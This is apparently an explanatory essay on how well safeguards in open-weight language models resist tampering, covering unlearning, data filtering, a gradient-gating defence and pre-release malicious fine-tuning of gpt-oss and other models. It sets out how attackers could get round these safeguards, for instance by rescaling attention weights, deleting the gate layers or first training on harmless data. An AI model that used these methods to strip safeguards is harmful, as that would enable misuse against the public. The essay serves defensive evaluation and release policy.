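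Information can also remain in a model after its effect has almost vanished. Suppose a one-weight model starts at zero and trains at a learning rate of 0.5. It sees one harmful example, whose label is $+1$ or $-1$, and many safe examples with the label 0. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at $\pm0.5$. If ten safe examples follow it, the weight ends at about $\pm0.0005$. The label can be read from the sign in both cases, so the weight contains the full 1 bit of information about it. But an attacker who trains on the harmful example at a learning rate of 0.1 needs 16 steps to reach a loss of 0.005 in the first case and 22 in the second. The attacker would also need 22 steps if the model had never seen the example.

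These tiny models were built to demonstrate a point, but Rosati and colleagues also tried unlearning on BERT-Tiny, a small language model they had trained to sort news articles. They estimated that the unlearned model's final layer contained less information about the forgotten categories than that of a network with random weights, although its earlier layers contained slightly more. Yet the unlearned model relearned the categories in about 250 steps, while the random network had not learned them after 1,000. Reparameterizing one unlearned model cut its relearning time from 280 steps to 25, but both versions did best at the highest learning rate tested, so higher rates might have narrowed the difference.

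### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues then tested the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They used a reparameterization of attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each token should draw on the others. The model multiplies each token's vector by a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, and compares the results using dot products. Replacing the matrices with

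$$\alpha W_Q \quad\text{and}\quad W_K/\alpha$$

leaves every dot product the same. With $\alpha=8$, a training step has 64 times as much effect on the keys as before and one sixty-fourth as much on the queries. The change requires no data and takes one pass through the matrices.

The attack trained all the weights on 1,173 of the biosecurity questions for 293 steps, using plain gradient descent on small batches and one learning rate. The researchers measured accuracy every 25 steps. The table gives averages over three random seeds, except for the number of steps, which is a median.

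| Model | $\alpha$ | Steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions (%) | Final accuracy, new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3 | 54.0 |

Rescaling the filtered model made it match the ordinary unfiltered model on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model made it slower than the filtered one, although it had seen all the hazardous text. A developer comparing only the released versions could therefore mistake the effect of the coordinates for the effect of filtering.

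In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues go further and call the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* an artefact of the parameterization. Their experiment does not establish this, because it compares a filtered model they had sped up with an unfiltered model they had not. The attacker's best rescaling might also speed up the unfiltered model, and the gap could then return. Even without that, the filtered model was still six points behind on new questions, though with only 100 questions the true gap could be larger or smaller.

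The attack was also very different from the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which reported resistance over 10,000 steps of training on scientific documents. This attack trained the models on test questions, and the unscaled filtered model was only 25 steps slower than the unfiltered one, the smallest difference the researchers could detect. Training on questions can teach a model to exploit flaws in the test. The unscaled filtered model scored 45.3% on new questions, about what it would get by always choosing the longest answer, so it may have improved without learning much new biology.

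Rosati and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion, where they say that their result limits what information can certify on its own, and that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attack. The first claim is well supported, since the one-step example is enough to rule out a certificate based only on mutual information. The example does not settle whether filtering slows real attackers. Researchers could test that by repeating the 10,000-step attack on both models, choosing the best rescaling and learning rate for each.

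Rescaling also cannot supply facts that were missing from a model's training data. An attacker would need text containing those facts to train them in, and O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise. So filtering still depends on an assumption about attackers, that they cannot easily obtain the missing text. This assumption is weakest for information that is already public.

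## What a defence can claim, and how developers decide on release

Filtering helps only if attackers cannot easily get the text that was removed, and the other defences also depend on assumptions about attackers. A developer can state these assumptions in the claim, so that "this model is tamper-resistant" means it resists particular attacks, which other people can check. If the claim covers too little, the developer can withhold part of the model, or attack the model before release and decide whether it is still safe enough to publish.

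### What an exact claim contains

An exact claim has to specify:

- the data the attacker trains on, and how they relate to the defender's data
- the loss the attacker minimises
- the optimiser, with its learning rates and schedules
- which parameters the attacker trains
- the starting weights, including any changes the attacker makes before training
- the budget, including preparation and failed attempts
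- how much general ability the attacker is willing to lose

It also needs a measure of harm and a threshold, as hitting times do. Suppose preparation costs $c_0$, and the attacker then makes $n$ training runs of $T$ steps at a cost of $c$ per step. For a family of attacks $\mathfrak{A}$ and a budget $C$, the claim is that

$$c_0 + nTc \le C \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathcal{L}_h(\theta') > \epsilon \;\text{ or }\; \mathcal{L}_c(\theta') > \kappa$$

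for every model $\theta'$ that these runs produce. In other words, whatever the attacker gets for that money is either not harmful enough or not capable enough.

Including preparation can greatly reduce the number of steps a developer can claim an attack needs. Suppose an attack takes 5,000 steps on the released weights, but only 50 if the attacker first rescales them, which takes as much work as ten steps. A developer who considers only the released weights can correctly report 5,000 steps. With preparation included, the figure is at most 60.

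Experiments support such a claim only for attacks somebody has run. An attack-relative certificate comes with a proof but covers only one protocol.

### Rewriting a claim about a partly protected model

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes its assumptions in unusual detail, which makes its result a good one to rewrite. It assumes that users can train most of the released weights but cannot alter a small protected part, which the developer might, for example, encrypt or merge with neighbouring computations so that it is hard to remove.

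The protected part consists of two fixed layers after the model's last Transformer layer (Transformer layers are the repeated blocks that make up most of a language model). At that point, the model represents each token by a row vector $h$. The first fixed layer rescales this vector:

$$O(h) = (hWh^\top)\,h.$$

The second layer reverses the rescaling, so the model's outputs stay the same. The developer builds the matrix $W$ from directions that known harmful examples hardly use, which makes $hW$ nearly zero for those examples. During training, a gate calculates

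$$r(h) = \frac{\lVert hW\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

and sets the gradient to zero if this ratio is at or below a threshold $\tau$. For example, suppose $W$ keeps only the second entry of a two-entry vector and $\tau = 0.0036$. The gate blocks the gradient for $h = (1, 0.001)$, whose ratio is about 0.001, but lets it through for $h = (1, 0.01)$. An example with a blocked gradient teaches the earlier layers nothing.

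Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B with three collections of harmful examples. On one collection, fine-tuning raised the Llama model's rate of harmful responses from 1% to 74% without the gate, but the rate stayed at 1% with it. With the gate, the rate did not rise in any of the six combinations of model and collection.

A short version of this result would be that the safeguard stops malicious fine-tuning from making the model more harmful. An exact version is much narrower:

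> The attacker starts from the released weights and leaves the protected layers and the gate in place. They train only the last five Transformer layers, on about 100 harmful examples that the developer already holds. The training minimises ordinary prediction error using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00004, on a single 80 GB processor. It does not raise the rate of harmful responses.

Even this version is incomplete, because the paper's training settings do not include a number of steps or a maximum loss of general ability.

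The result is also less surprising when written out like this. The developer had set the threshold at the highest ratio among their own harmful examples, and the attacker trained on examples from the same set. The gate blocked all of them, so the five layers received no gradient.

The exact claim also suggests what an attacker would try next. Because the two fixed layers cancel, they leave the true gradient unchanged. The blocking comes entirely from the gate, an extra rule that the training software has to apply. Someone with an ordinary downloaded file could leave out the rule or delete both layers. Huang and colleagues exclude such attacks on the grounds that protection would make them require substantial resources, but they have made only a preliminary attempt to build it. An attacker could also train any open weights that come after the gate, such as the matrix that turns the final vector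 into token probabilities. The experiments did not test this.

The paper's own rules allow another attack. Huang and colleagues continued training the Qwen model on data that they describe as harmless and that differed from the developer's examples. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the gate still blocked all the harmful examples afterwards, but at 0.0003 it blocked none. An attacker could therefore train on harmless data first and then harmful data, although the paper does not report how capable the model was after training at the higher rate.

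### What a partly protected release gives up

Protecting some of the weights changes which attacks are possible, so the developer has to predict less about the attacker. But users lose some of the benefits of an open-weight model. They cannot freely inspect, edit or remove the protected part, and they depend on whatever software or hardware protects it. Ordinary training may also suffer, since the gate blocked 21% of the safe examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama on the hardest of the three collections.

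Covering more kinds of harm makes this worse. The exact version of the method ran out of directions that no harmful example used once it had between 13 and 91 such examples, depending on the model and collection. An approximate version could handle more. In one test, with a threshold that blocked 95% of harmful examples, it let through all the safe examples when built from about 200 harmful ones, but only a little over 60% when built from 500.

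Casper and colleagues discuss other ways for a developer to share a model while keeping some control over it. In a split deployment, the developer keeps some of the layers on its own servers and users run the rest. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model, and researchers do not yet know how much harder this becomes for larger models or larger hidden parts. Each new token also requires communication with the server, which slows the model down. Another option is to encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Casper and colleagues do not count these as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently, but they see them as possible steps towards one.

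### Prevention, added cost and accidents

A developer might claim that a safeguard prevents attacks, that it increases the resources they require, or that it protects people who are not trying to attack anything. Each claim needs different evidence.

A developer can claim that a defence prevents attacks only if the developer has a robustness certificate whose bound exceeds the attacker's budget, or if the family of attacks is small enough to test in full.

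When developers claim that a defence makes attacks more expensive, they are comparing the cheapest successful attack on the defended model with the cheapest on an undefended one. The best evidence comes from people who know how the defence works, did not build it and are trying hard to break it. Casper and colleagues note that papers on defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers tested the defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

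The attacker may also have a cheaper option than breaking the safeguard. Let $c_u$ and $c_d$ be the costs of attacking the undefended and defended models, and let $c_a$ be the cost of getting an equally useful harmful model elsewhere. The defence adds only

$$\min(c_d, c_a) - \min(c_u, c_a)$$

to the attacker's costs. If it raises the cost of an attack from $20 to $2,000, but adapting a rival model costs $50, the added cost is $30.

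Making a safeguard more expensive to remove is worthwhile when the cost exceeds what an attacker expects to gain, and when each attacker has to pay it separately. A fraudster who expects to make $500 will still pay $200 to remove a safeguard, but probably not $1,000. Often, however, attackers don't each have to pay. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2026 by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, distinguishes four kinds of actor: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. Ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has already modified. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with their refusals removed have appeared since its release.

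Making attacks harder can still be useful if it delays attackers. A few months' delay before they can use a new hacking ability would help if software companies spent those months fixing flaws.

Protection against accidents is the easiest of the three to test. Ordinary users do not search for the most damaging training run, so a random sample of their runs is good evidence about the rest. If 300 randomly chosen runs all leave the safeguard intact, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs would break it. The sample has to reflect the data and software that people use, and the result is not evidence about deliberate attacks.

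A developer can also add a safeguard outside the weights by publishing a guard model, which screens prompts and responses for harmful content, alongside the main model. According to the framework, anyone can switch the guard model off, but it still helps prevent accidental misuse and gives other developers something to build on.

### Fine-tuning a model for harm before release

A developer can also assume that the safeguards will fail and find out how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI writes in its model card for gpt-oss that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways" a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b.

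The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's software for reinforcement learning.

They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in two areas.

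For biology, the model learned to use a web browser while working on a mix of public and internal datasets. Its weakest skill was finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers also made a dataset for this by having another model, o3, insert errors into procedures from the internet. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. They let it use a command line and a browser but blocked websites that contained solutions.

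OpenAI wanted to know whether the model would reach what it calls High capability. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI mainly compared the model with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below this level.

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Training helped little with cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve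 75% of them. Like o3, it solved none of the five simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, partly because other open-weight models already did about as well on most biology tests. The comparison used those models without malicious fine-tuning, so it probably understates what attackers could do with them.

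METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. For example, OpenAI added the dataset of faulty procedures after METR asked for training data closer to one of the tests. METR also asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close the model came.

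Thinking Machines, an American AI company, did a similar study before releasing its Inkling model on 15 July 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* states that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard for an open-weight model. The company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related and cyber tasks. Their abilities were comparable to those of existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

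Thinking Machines' study seems to have covered a narrower set of attackers than OpenAI's. The company's post describes training that removed refusals, but not training to make the models better at biology or hacking, and it gives no scores.

### The worst result found and the worst possible

However carefully a developer does this, it tests only a sample of the possible attacks. If the developer tries attacks $A_1, \dots, A_n$ from a family $\mathfrak{A}$ and $S$ measures how useful the result is to an attacker, then

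$$\max_{i \le n} S(A_i(\theta)) \;\le\; \max_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} S(A(\theta)).$$

The worst result found is therefore a lower bound on the worst possible result. Simulated tampering gives a better estimate than ordinary testing because it raises this lower bound. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework describes the improvement as "tighter upper bounds", but no number of simulated attacks can give an upper bound.

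Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which a real attacker might do better. Their datasets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their model used simple tools, while other researchers have got better results by dividing work among several agents. They also did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. METR points out that OpenAI's threat model also excluded a case in which a biology company retrains the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publishes the result, and an attacker starts from that version.

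A developer can get some idea of how much its testing has missed by checking whether extra effort still raises the model's scores. Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each biology question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve its scores. Three other approaches to the cyber tasks each added at most four percentage points. These results suggest that more work on those methods would add little, but a different method might still work.

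Even so, a study like this has an advantage over testing a defence with simulated attacks, because its conclusion does not depend on the safeguard surviving. If a model without refusals is still not dangerous after extra training, it matters much less whether someone can remove the refusals. That reasoning works only while models are too weak to be made dangerous this way. Once a developer's own attack produces a dangerous model, the developer needs a safeguard that lasts or has to withhold the weights.

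Comparing each new model with those already available can also miss a large total increase in danger, because every release can pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### What the 2026 guidance asks for

Few developers report any of this testing. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI's documentation reported tests of tampering, and none mentioned training a model to resist it. Some developers may have done such work without publishing it.

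Casper and colleagues ask evaluators to test more than fine-tuning. An attacker can also delete some of a model's weights, merge it with another model, store its weights at lower precision or train a new model to imitate it. Since nobody can test every combination, they want researchers to find out which attacks an evaluation needs and which are redundant. They also note that researchers measure attacks in different units, including tokens, steps, computation and human effort, which makes results hard to compare. Exact claims that state the attacker's full budget would make comparison easier.

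The framework places greater demands on developers. They need to do worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning before release, and auditors need full access to the weights. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also recommends such access. Under the framework, developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it, and set lower thresholds for dangerous capabilities than for a closed model. They should also repeat the relevant tests after any major change to the training data, methods or tools.

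The results put a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone maliciously fine-tunes the model. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

The framework leaves the boundaries between these zones largely to judgement. Developers are expected to weigh a model's capabilities, likely attackers and uses against society's ability to cope with the harm, but the framework gives no formula or minimum set of attacks. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones. They are, however, expected to report the extra uncertainty from not knowing how long safeguards will last.

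Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines proposes adding a hosted fine-tuning stage, in which customers choose their own data and loss but the weights stay on the company's machines. The company can then watch for misuse and withdraw access, and it learns how people modify the model while it can still change its plans. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence is enough to move a model from one stage to the next.
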